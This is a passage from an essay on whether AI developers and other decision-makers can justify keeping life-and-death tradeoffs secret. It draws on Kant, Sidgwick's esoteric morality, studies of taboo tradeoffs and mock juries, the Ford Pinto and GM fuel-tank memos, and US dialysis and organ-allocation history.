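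A published rule can still leave out its reasons. A hospital might announce that it offers no dialysis to patients over 75 and never explain why. Rawls's later idea of public reason addresses this gap by requiring people to justify political power with reasons that they can reasonably expect all free and equal citizens to endorse. The claim that dialysis gives younger patients more extra years might qualify as such a reason, though many would dispute it, while the claim that older patients complain less would not.

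### Sidgwick and the case for secret morality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued almost the opposite of Kant. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick concluded that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. For example, he argued that a few lies do more good than harm, but if everyone openly accepted such lies as legitimate, the feeling against lying would weaken and people would lie far too often. So it may be right to tell a useful lie but wrong to defend it in public. Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

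Philosophers call views like this esoteric morality. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it when deciding what to do.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the English philosopher Bernard Williams calls Sidgwick's version "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Sidgwick's theory needs an elite who understand that honesty and loyalty are useful devices, and a wider population who simply value them. Williams objects that this outlook is indifferent to social transparency and that Sidgwick had a deluded idea of what the elite would be like. Luban similarly argues that showing the public is ignorant doesn't justify secrecy, because defenders of secrecy must also show that leaders, as societies actually choose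 them, know better. A company's engineers may know far more than callers about an ambulance system's error rate, but that doesn't make them better judges of how many callers' deaths are acceptable.

In 2010 the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, accepting that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate. The Polish version of the paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), matches a case to each part of Sidgwick's argument. One case concerns charity. If telling people to give away everything they can spare makes them cynical, while asking for 10% of their income raises more money, a consequentialist should publicly ask for 10% but privately tell the rare person who could give much more to do so.

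In a harder case, a soldier faces a mandatory life sentence for desertion and begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know what he did. The general quietly posts him behind the lines and orders the officers to destroy the records. The children keep their father, and since nobody else finds out, other soldiers have no new reason to desert. But another father who deserted in front of his whole platoon would get life. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that people who act in secret must be willing to let others do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, but they count the secrecy as one of those circumstances. Two men who did the same thing are then treated differently because one had more witnesses, and the general never has to justify this to the second man's children.

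Their most notorious case is a surgeon who could kill one patient on the operating table, without anyone suspecting, and use the organs to save four others. They accept that this would be right if the secrecy were perfect. They also say that real surgeons can never be certain of secrecy, that patients who heard of such a killing would be afraid to go to hospital, and that it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it. These concessions make the defence of little use as a guide to policy, because a policy runs for years and involves many people, so perfect secrecy is even less likely than in one operation.

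De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a stronger case against philosophers who make publicity part of the definition of morality. If morality is public by definition, nobody has to ask whether a secret act could be right, and that question is worth asking. This argument doesn't defeat Williams's and Luban's objections, which don't depend on a definition. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also criticise the philosopher Brad Hooker, who had accepted that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for open acknowledgement and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010).

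Defending esoteric morality in print also gives people reason to distrust the defender, as Sidgwick foresaw. After a debate in which Singer proposed that people give roughly 10% of their income, the economist Bryan Caplan suspected that Singer was hiding a far more demanding standard. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, published on Bet On It, Caplan takes the 2010 paper as strong confirmation. He may be wrong about Singer, but listeners can't easily check. An AI company that endorsed useful deception would face the same suspicion even when it truthfully said its system was safe.

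### Secrets that the public approves

Some secrecy is compatible with openness because people have openly debated and approved a rule that lets officials withhold particular facts. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, quoted in *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy". "Second order" here refers to openness about the rule, not to who bears a risk. Persad's *Transparency Trade-offs* uses "transparency transparency" for a similar idea, openness about how officials decide what to disclose.

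Closed jury deliberation passes this test. Everyone knows that jurors talk in private, and the usual reason is to protect their impartiality. Privacy may also help them change their minds. James Madison thought it did so for the delegates who drafted the American constitution in 1787, because a public commitment would have held them to their first opinions. Announcing the rule doesn't defeat its purpose, because what the jurors say stays private. The evidence and the verdict normally remain public.

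The public can approve the rule without knowing whether jurors abuse it. Some American jurors have condemned defendants because of their race. In 2017 the Supreme Court required courts to hear evidence that jurors had made racially biased statements, but defendants can rarely find out what jurors said in private. This makes it hard for the public to know when the rule needs changing, even though it can change the rule openly.

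A rule that lets AI developers withhold security details, such as how they protect a model from theft and which wording gets past its safeguards, passes for the same reason as the jury rule. A developer can announce that it doesn't publish attack methods without revealing them. Even refusing to confirm that a particular weakness exists can pass. American agencies give this kind of answer, called a Glomar response, when admitting that a document exists would reveal its contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the practice as compatible with publicity if people can openly discuss the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks.

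But jurors are outsiders with no stake in the verdict, whereas a developer may profit from secrecy. A developer that also decides what counts as a security detail can stretch the category to cover anything embarrassing. Governments have faced the same temptation. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Dorota Mokrosinska, Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how British ministers vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, using a power meant for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always be the ones vetoed.

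Mokrosinska concludes that necessity alone can't make secrecy legitimate, because officials can treat each new threat as a reason to lower the threshold for secrecy. People may later be glad that officials kept a secret, but Mokrosinska calls this vindication rather than justification, since no principle authorised the secrecy beforehand. For AI, this suggests that someone other than the developer should set the limits of the security rule and that an outside inspector should see what the public doesn't. A developer that went beyond the rule in an emergency would have to admit this afterwards and let others judge its decision.

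### Four deployment policies

The different versions of the condition give different results for four policies that an AI company might adopt.

| Policy | Possible disclosure (Kant) | Actual disclosure (Rawls) | Reasons that people at risk could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We accept 30 deaths to prevent 100" | Passes, unless many callers stop calling | Passes if the company publishes the figures | Passes if every group of callers benefits |
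| "We deploy because a rival will" | Fails, because the rival hurries | Fails for the same reason | Fails, unless the company's system is safer |
| "We withhold the method of a dangerous misuse" | Passes as a general rule | Passes if the rule is public and someone checks it | Passes |
| "We withhold our estimate of the risk" | Usually passes | Fails | Fails, with a narrow exception |

In the ambulance example, announcing that the company accepts 30 deaths to prevent 100 could defeat the policy by scaring people away from calling. Suppose 7,000 callers a year would die without an ambulance. If the announcement scared off one in a hundred of them, 70 more people would die, cancelling the system's net benefit of 70 lives. The policy would then fail Kant's test. It would still pass with Luban's amendment if those callers were safer with the new system than with human dispatchers, because their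 fear would be unfounded. Patients who avoided the organ-taking surgeon's hospital would have much better grounds for fear, since the surgeon would deliberately kill someone who had come for help.

The result changes if the deaths fall mainly on one group. Suppose the system handles certain accents badly, and people with those accents make up 20 of the 30 people it kills but only 5 of the 100 it saves. To be honest with this group, the company would have to say, "We accept 20 of your deaths to prevent 5." They would have good reason to object, and the company couldn't answer them by repeating the total. Its original announcement was accurate but too general to show how the policy affected them.

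Kant describes a case much like deploying a system because a rival will. A state that announced it would attack any neighbour that was growing too strong would provoke the neighbour to strike first. Likewise, a company that announces it will release its system to beat a rival gives the rival a reason to hurry. Under Luban's amendment this proves little, because the rival's haste is not a moral complaint. The stronger objection is that a caller who asks why she faces the risk is told only that someone else would have imposed it anyway. If both companies say this, each is using the other as an excuse, and neither excuse would be true if both waited. A company could offer a better reason if its own system would kill 30 callers a year and the rival's would kill 50, but it would need to publish evidence for both figures.

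The policy passes the publicity test if it is changed to "We will wait as long as our rivals wait," which can work only if the rivals know about it. Kant proposed that maxims which need publicity to achieve their purpose agree with right. This principle is too broad, since terrorists' threats also need publicity, but it is useful for conditional promises, because a company that means to keep one has good reason to publish it.

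Withholding the method of a dangerous misuse is easier to defend. Suppose a company's testers find wording that makes its model give usable instructions for a biological weapon. Publishing the wording would defeat the purpose, much like announcing the date of a police raid. But the company could publish its rule against disclosing such methods without helping attackers, and the people at risk have an obvious reason to support that rule. The rule shouldn't normally allow the company to hide that its testers found a serious weakness. If that news would help an attacker before the problem was fixed, the company could delay the announcement and tell the inspector immediately.

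Kant's version can be too weak to rule out the last policy, because a company can announce that it doesn't publish risk estimates and keep selling, especially to customers who have no alternative. The announcement would undermine the policy only if the aim was to keep people from worrying. The policy fails Rawls's version, because callers can't learn what risk the company has accepted on their behalf or check whether it keeps within that limit. It also fails second-order publicity. People can approve secrecy about attack methods without knowing the methods, but they can't judge whether 30 deaths are acceptable without knowing that the number is 30.

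The company might answer, as Sidgwick would, that people will misread the estimate and make worse decisions. This could happen, particularly if the estimate is very uncertain. But the argument depends on the company being right about the risk, and secrecy excludes outsiders who might correct its mistakes. If the company published only low estimates, people would also learn to treat its silence as bad news, so it would have to withhold the low estimates too to keep the high ones secret. Publishing a range with an explanation is a simpler way to address misreading.

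Another argument for disclosure doesn't depend on how people react. Macuga (2025), in *Transparency as a double-edged sword*, argues that authorities who explain a coercive policy, such as a vaccine mandate, treat people as capable of reasoning, which makes the policy more legitimate even if many never read the explanation. Macuga adds that hiding a policy's disadvantages seems worse than hiding facts in its favour. The argument applies fairly well to an ambulance service, because callers can't choose another one in an emergency. It is weaker for an optional chatbot, though some chatbots put non-users at risk.

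Publishing a few of the estimates would help attackers. If nine in ten attempts to get past a safeguard succeed, for example, publishing that figure would reveal the weakness. The company could give the figure to the inspector and publish only the overall harm it expects. This doesn't justify withholding the ambulance system's 30 deaths, because knowing that number wouldn't help anyone attack the system.

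## How people react when a tradeoff is stated

Kant had to imagine how people would react to an announcement such as "We accept 30 deaths to prevent 100." Psychologists and economists have since measured such reactions, mostly by giving people a short story about somebody who weighs a life against something else and asking how angry it makes them. The results bear on the main argument for concealment, that stating a tradeoff is itself harmful. The studies measure public acceptance and can't establish legitimacy.

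### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) sorts tradeoffs by whether each side is a sacred value or an ordinary good. A sacred value is one that a community treats as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. A routine tradeoff exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. A taboo tradeoff exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as a child's life for money. A tragic tradeoff sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's. People may not act on the values they profess to be sacred. Calabresi's students, for example, refused the evil deity's gift, but most of them presumably still drove.

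People disagree about which exchanges are taboo. Between 1991 and 1994 the team recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected 90 who were consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine exchanges that American law didn't allow, such as buying votes, organs or adoption rights for orphans. The forbidden exchanges scored 4.48 on an index of outrage, against 2.68 for the routine ones. But libertarians hardly minded the forbidden exchanges, Marxists also disliked many of the routine purchases, and liberals were more offended than conservatives by the idea of paying for a doctor or a lawyer. Whether a company's tradeoff is taboo therefore depends on who is judging it.

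### The hospital director

In the team's second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital. He must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, the hospital has only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too.

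The researchers also varied how difficult Robert found the decision and whether he saved Johnny, which made eight stories. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much thought. Each participant read one story and rated the decision on seven-point scales, for example from moral to immoral. The researchers combined six of these ratings into an outrage score.

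| Robert's decision | Slow and difficult | Quick and easy |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: keeps the $1 million for the hospital | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People were angry when Robert chose the money, but it hardly mattered to them which of the two boys he saved. When he chose between two children, people thought better of him if he had agonised over it. When he chose between a child and money, they thought worse of him for agonising, even if he ended up saving the child. He scored 3.4 when he saved Johnny after long thought and 1.5 when he did so at once. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted this on the principle that "to compare is to destroy", meaning that someone who seriously considers a price for a child's life has already failed to treat it as sacred.

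The participants also said whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him. They judged him most harshly when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. Finally, they said whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Those who had read a taboo story were more willing (4.9 against 4.1), perhaps because they wanted to cleanse themselves of the thought of it. The researchers concede that the story may instead have convinced people that hospitals needed more help.

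Only about 28 people read each of the eight stories. The reversal between the taboo and tragic stories is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between individual stories are less reliable. A bigger problem is that the $1 million could pay for equipment and good doctors, which also save patients. Robert was therefore arguably choosing between one identified child and several statistical lives, much as Massachusetts was when it considered paying for liver transplants. The story mentions salaries but not those patients. If it had said that the money would save four other children, the same budget decision would have been a tragic tradeoff.

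Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people respond to taboo tradeoffs with outrage but often go along with them once someone reframes them as tragic or routine. This is encouraging or alarming, depending on whether the new description is true. A developer that released the ambulance system untested could say that it did so to save the 100 callers who would otherwise have died that year, or to avoid paying testers for a year. Both explanations might be accurate, but the public would probably hear only the first.

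### What the Pinto memo was

The most famous taboo tradeoff in business is a memo by the Ford Motor Company. In the popular story, Ford calculated that paying off the families of people who burned to death in its Pinto, a cheap small car, would cost less than an $11 repair. The arithmetic is real. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints it. Ford's analysts estimated that a design change would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, and valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each:

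180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

The change would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million in total. By this calculation it wasn't worth making, but it would have been if the analysts had valued a death at about $690,000 or more.

Much of the rest of the story is wrong. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that the memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not the fires after rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious. Ford wrote it because a federal regulator was planning a safety rule. According to a summary on the legal blog Overlawyered, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in a 1991 article that the memo concerned American cars in general and didn't consider lawsuits. The figure of 12.5 million vehicles supports him, since Ford sold far fewer in a year. Yet even specialists have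 repeated the popular version. The psychologist Robert MacCoun wrote in a law review article, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that Ford had used the analysis to reject an $11 change to each Pinto.

The corrections clear Ford of budgeting for lawsuits over customers' deaths, at least in this memo, but not of putting too low a value on life. Viscusi, an American economist who thinks companies should do such analyses, calls the $200,000 figure a serious flaw. He says Ford took it from typical court awards, which mainly replace a dead person's lost income. That is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's account, but whatever its source, the figure was far below the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk.

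The verdict most associated with the Pinto came from a 1972 crash in which another car hit one from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The court later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

A General Motors (GM) memo fits the legend better. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, also valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a human fatality is "really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 a car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later reduced to around $1 billion. Viscusi's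 own calculation supports the victims' case. Moving the tank on five million cars a year would have cost about $43 million and, by his figures, prevented 55 deaths, or roughly $780,000 per death prevented, when economists put the VSL at about $7 million.

### Viscusi's mock juries

Viscusi tested whether jurors were angry at GM for valuing lives too low or for valuing them at all. In the study, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car company that had not changed an electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, which is $4 million per life or $400 per car. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. In a follow-up, 206 more people read two other versions of the scenario.

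| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such analyses had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

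The federal car safety regulator itself used the $3 million figure, so the company that followed the government's method received ten times the punishment of the company that did no calculation. Viscusi suggests anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. On this view, jurors wanted to send a message by awarding more than the company's own price for a life, so a higher price led to a higher award. The awards fit this explanation, since both medians are between three and five times the company's figure. If jurors had simply been disgusted by a low price, the lower price should have drawn the larger award.

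The result concerns the size of punitive awards more than their frequency. The abstract of Viscusi's original article, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), reports that analysis also made these awards more common, but his 2015 account describes no increase for the $800,000 version. There was little room for an increase, since 85% of people already favoured punitive awards.

The stories also differ in what the companies knew, apart from whether they priced lives. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" that the risk would be significant, while the companies that did one had worked out what risk they were accepting. Jurors might punish those companies more because ordinary morality treats knowingly endangering people as worse than doing so carelessly. The version with the unused analysis fits this explanation, because that company hadn't relied on a price for anyone's life and still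 received three times the punishment of the company that did no analysis. Jurors interviewed about a 1990s trial over a GM pickup truck kept returning to the words "they knew".

Viscusi regards the punishments as mistakes. He reasons that if preventing a death costs $4 million and the VSL is $3 million, the company was right to refuse and can't have been reckless. But by his own $7 million estimate for the same period, the jurors were right that the company should have spent the money, although this doesn't explain why they were more lenient toward the company that never checked.

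In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), the law professor Neal Feigenson reviews a book that collects this research and objects to the standard it applies to jurors. Jurors may believe that a company should prevent a foreseeable accident unless the cost is out of all proportion to the risk, and the law doesn't require them to think like economists. Feigenson adds that about 90 judges read a similar set of stories and nearly a third of them also chose punitive damages, a share that rose to 69% when 290 people had died. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), Viscusi stresses that judges did better than jurors. Judges did do better, but fewer of them would have chosen punitive damages if the right answer were obvious. ExxonMobil, which was then fighting a huge punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for part of the research. Feigenson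 doesn't dismiss the findings for that reason, and he thinks the gap between jurors and economists is real.

The size of the effect in a courtroom is less clear. In one study of trials in 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, compared with about 85% in Viscusi's stories. The comparison is rough because every company in his stories had declined a known safety improvement. MacCoun points out that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Viscusi's participants also decided alone. According to MacCoun, groups seem somewhat less prone to hindsight bias, but Feigenson notes that deliberation made mock juries' punitive awards larger and more erratic.

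Even a modest effect gives companies a reason not to write anything down. By 2007 GM had estimated that it would cost $100 million to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. It didn't recall them until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that anyone at GM had estimated the deaths. GM eventually acknowledged 13, which at the government's later VSL of $9.1 million comes to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. GM also told staff in a memo to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. Viscusi suspects that fear of juries helped create this culture, though he admits that the link is unproven. He proposes a legal safe harbour, under which plaintiffs couldn't use a company's risk analysis against it if the analysis followed the government's method and VSL. AI developers could ask for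 the same protection, but no government has an agreed method for most AI risks, so it would cover whatever method the developer chose.

### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Juries learn about a company's calculations from the lawyers suing it. A decision-maker who explains a tradeoff voluntarily might get a better hearing, and political scientists have tested this with public decisions, with mixed results. In an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in Jenny de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, those who perceived the decision-making as transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their perception depended largely on cues, such as statements by outside sources, and much less on how transparent the process actually was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

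The link between perceived transparency and acceptance is weaker evidence than the rest, since people who like a decision may be readier to call it open. If the finding about cues carries over to AI, a developer could gain acceptance by persuading a respected body to praise its openness, even if the developer published very little. Publishing everything might not increase acceptance if no outsider vouched for the developer.

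Openness can also backfire. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, cite earlier experiments by de Fine Licht and others in which transparency made decisions seem less legitimate, especially on contested topics. One explanation is motivated scepticism, in which people who dislike a conclusion look for faults in the argument for it, and a fuller account gives them more to find. The effect also depends on what the decision-maker reveals. In an experiment about new rules of conduct at a school, explaining the reasons for the rules raised acceptance, but describing the deliberations that led to them didn't.

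Tetlock's hospital study suggests why publishing deliberations is risky. If managers spent an hour comparing a child's life with a budget, the minutes would show readers the same hesitation that made participants angriest at Robert. Readers would probably be reassured, however, by minutes of a discussion about which of two children should get a liver. The publicity condition requires a policy and its reasons, which a decision-maker can usually supply without the minutes.

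Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,546 Dutch adults, on regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. Each regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules and had to choose between punishing it and giving it time to improve, which would spare its clients and staff. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others read that it had given the offender a second chance and imposed a penalty a year later, with or without the reasons and the procedure. Learning about the decision slightly increased trust in the school and health regulators, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. It did not measurably increase trust in the financial regulator.

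Some of that trust may have come from the decision rather than the openness. The Dutch participants generally preferred penalties to second chances, and the control group never learned that the regulator had penalised anyone. The school case is better evidence. There the penalty was a fine that would take money away from pupils, participants found the decision harder than the others, and a statement of reasons raised trust more than other kinds of disclosure did. But nobody's life was at stake in any of the three cases, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would react to news of 30 deaths.

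### Do people object to the tradeoff or to the money?

The evidence allows two readings. One is that people can't bear tradeoffs that involve a sacred value, so anyone who states such a tradeoff will suffer for it. The other is that people object to what someone took in exchange, such as money or profit, and would listen to a case for giving up some lives to save others. If the first is right, a developer that is honest about the ambulance system's 30 deaths will always suffer badly for it. If the second is right, a developer that really is saving 100 other people can state the tradeoff openly without suffering as much.

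The hospital experiment favours the second reading. People accepted that Robert had to let a child die, and they respected him for finding it hard. Viscusi's last version supports it too. In that version, the company also told jurors that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. In effect, it was trading lives for lives instead of lives for money, and the median award fell back to $1 million. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90% of people in Tetlock's research opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Hospitals and adoption agencies decide who gets an organ or a child all the time, so the objection is to selling them.

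But 76% of the people who read that last version still wanted to punish the company, and other results point the other way. One of the Malibu jurors complained that there was no evidence that GM's car was as safe as it could have been, a standard no car could meet. Consumers in another study would pay far more to cut a product's risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than for larger reductions that left some risk. In an experiment by Viscusi, an airline declined to make a $2,000 repair to a cargo door when the expected loss was $1,500. Between 74% and 78% of participants wanted punitive damages when only property was at risk, and about 95% did when lives were at risk. Trading property for money is routine by Tetlock's definition, so most of that anger can't have come from a violated sacred value. Skipping a cheap repair before a disaster seems to be enough to make people want to punish a company.

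Real jurors mix these objections. After the Malibu verdict, some said that GM had valued life too lightly, which is a complaint about the price. Another, Carl Vangelisti, said that people were "just like numbers" to the company, which is a complaint about counting. A higher VSL might have satisfied the first group, but it would not have satisfied Vangelisti.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 488 Germans about using generative AI to give citizens legal advice and to settle disputes in place of a human judge. It concludes that citizens can identify a wide range of risks and benefits and reason about them in complex ways. For example, someone might worry about bias and still value cheaper access to the law. This gives some support to the idea that people will weigh risks against benefits. But the survey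 invited respondents to do the weighing themselves, and people may react much less favorably when a company tells them it has already weighed a risk and decided for them.

An experiment based on the ambulance case could separate the explanations. Every participant would read that the system will kill 30 callers a year. One group would read that the developer accepts those deaths to save 100 others, a second that it does so to save the health service money, and a third that it does so to release before a rival. A fourth group would read that the developer never made an estimate and the deaths emerged later. If people object to tradeoffs as such, the first three developers should anger them about equally. If they object to trading lives for money, the first should anger them much less than the second. If the fourth angers them least, people are punishing developers for knowing about the deaths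 in advance, as Viscusi's jurors may have done, and developers would have a reason not to make estimates.

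## Priority rules: who gets a donated organ

Viscusi's jurors and Tetlock's participants judged hypothetical decisions, but Americans with failing kidneys have lived under three real systems for deciding who gets treatment. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get dialysis. From the 1970s the federal government paid for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. Money alone can't supply transplants, so a national network publishes rules that rank the patients for each donated organ. By 2024 the organisations that place the organs were departing from the ranking almost one time in five, usually without the patients knowing.

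### From a committee to a budget

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, and his colleagues developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that a machine could clean their blood every week for years. Until then doctors had used this treatment, dialysis, mainly to carry people through short illnesses. A dialysis centre opened in Seattle in 1962 with places for only a handful of patients. Doctors first excluded children, most people over 45 and anyone they considered medically unsuitable. A committee of seven then chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a trade union leader, a state official and a surgeon.

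The public learned how the committee chose patients when the journalist Shana Alexander described it in *Life* magazine in November 1962. Nobody had given the members criteria, so they made up their own. They considered a patient's income, marital status, number of children, education, job and emotional stability, and counted church work in the patient's favour. Critics objected that the committee was rewarding people who resembled its members. In 1968 the physician David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

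The outcry is weak evidence that the public can't bear open choices about who lives, because the committee had no published rule. A patient couldn't find out beforehand what would count, or afterwards why someone else was chosen. Some critics, such as the ethicist James Childress, wanted hospitals to draw lots among the medically suitable, which would have been just as open a choice.

Congress made such committees unnecessary in October 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. The Senate debated the amendment for about half an hour. Because the first-order decision was to pay for nearly all the dialysis that patients needed, nobody had to make the second-order decision of how to rank them.

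Supporters expected the programme to cost about $250 million a year by its fourth year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026), taxpayers now spend $52 billion a year on kidney failure, about twice NASA's budget. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase, and growth in the number of patients explains much more. The money keeps several hundred thousand people alive, but Congress made no similar promise to people dying of other diseases. They had to compete for the rest of the budget, and the tradeoff was much harder to see because no committee ever compared them with the patients on dialysis.

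### How a match run works

Kidney patients generally live longer and better with a transplant than on dialysis, and about 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. An average of 13 people a day die waiting for an organ, according to GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog. In 1984 Congress provided for a national system to distribute organs, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Its members include the hospitals that perform transplants and 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations. Each of these organisations covers one region, asking donors' families for consent and finding recipients. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

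A match run is the ranked list of patients that the network's computer produces for one organ. The computer first drops patients whose blood type or size doesn't suit the organ, and those whose hospitals have said in advance that they would refuse it. It then ranks everyone left. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) explains that waiting time counts most for kidneys. Children get extra priority, and so do people near the donor and people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. The best kidneys go first to younger patients and others likely to live long after a transplant.

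These criteria are all value judgments, and because the network publishes them, people can object. Until October 2024, the formula that predicts how long a kidney will last gave kidneys from Black donors a worse score. A committee of the network argued that race is a poor stand-in for genetics, and the network removed race from the formula. He, Thomas and Reed (2026) found in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* that the number of Black donors' kidneys in the top category rose from 300 to 711 over the next year.

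The procurement organisation offers the organ to the hospital of the first patient on the list, and the hospital has an hour to answer. If it refuses, the next hospital has 30 minutes. A kidney stays usable for up to 48 hours outside the body, and surgeons transplant the average one after about 20. If every hospital took its full time, 39 could answer in 20 hours. The list moves faster than that in practice, because offers can start before surgeons remove the kidney and a hospital often refuses for many of its patients at once. Even so, hospitals refuse some kidneys for hundreds of patients before one accepts.

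The surgeon refuses an organ on the patient's behalf, and hospitals generally don't tell patients about it. The rules allow this discretion, but it can greatly affect how long a patient waits. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes Katherine Screws, whose hospital had predicted a wait of about six months. After a procurement organisation showed her how much hospitals differ in what they accept, she moved to another one and had her transplant within weeks. A researcher told Neergaard that kidney patients at one hospital may get a transplant 16 times as fast as patients at another. So even when everyone follows the published ranking, it only partly determines who gets an organ.

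### Skipping the list

Allocation out of sequence means giving an organ to someone lower on the list without first offering it to the people above them, when the network's policy doesn't allow skipping them. If the people above were offered the organ and refused it, the allocation is still in sequence.

Marcus Edsall-Parr was 15 and had spent nearly ten years on the transplant waiting list when he came first in line for a kidney that matched him unusually well. According to The New York Times' *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), the kidney had already gone to an Illinois hospital for another operation, which fell through. It had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, so there was time to send it to Marcus. Instead, the procurement organisation made the Illinois hospital an "open offer", which lets a hospital give the organ to any patient it likes.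 The hospital chose a man 3,557 places below Marcus who had been waiting less than six months. Marcus later received a worse kidney and still needed dialysis.

The share of organs allocated out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to Wilkerson (2025), *AOOS Workgroup Update*, by the chair of a federal working group. Other counts differ by a few points because they use other definitions or cover only kidneys. For example, Yu and colleagues find 22.6% for kidneys from dead donors in 2024.

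Several pressures pushed the figure up. In 2020 the government decided to grade procurement organisations on how many organs they obtained and placed, and to close the worst performers from 2026. The organisations responded by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which hospitals are quicker to refuse. Regulators and insurers judge hospitals by how many patients survive the first year, which gives them a reason to be choosy. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, adds in Glasgow (2025), *Designing a Better Allocation System for 'Out of Sequence' Deceased Donor Organs*, that a new distribution system sent organs all over the country. With an open offer, a procurement organisation can place an organ with a phone call, save on staff and collect the same fee.

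Once organisations had the exception, they widened it. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis began requiring open offers for any kidney that had been outside the body for 12 hours. It later cut the limit to eight hours, then to six.

### What the records showed

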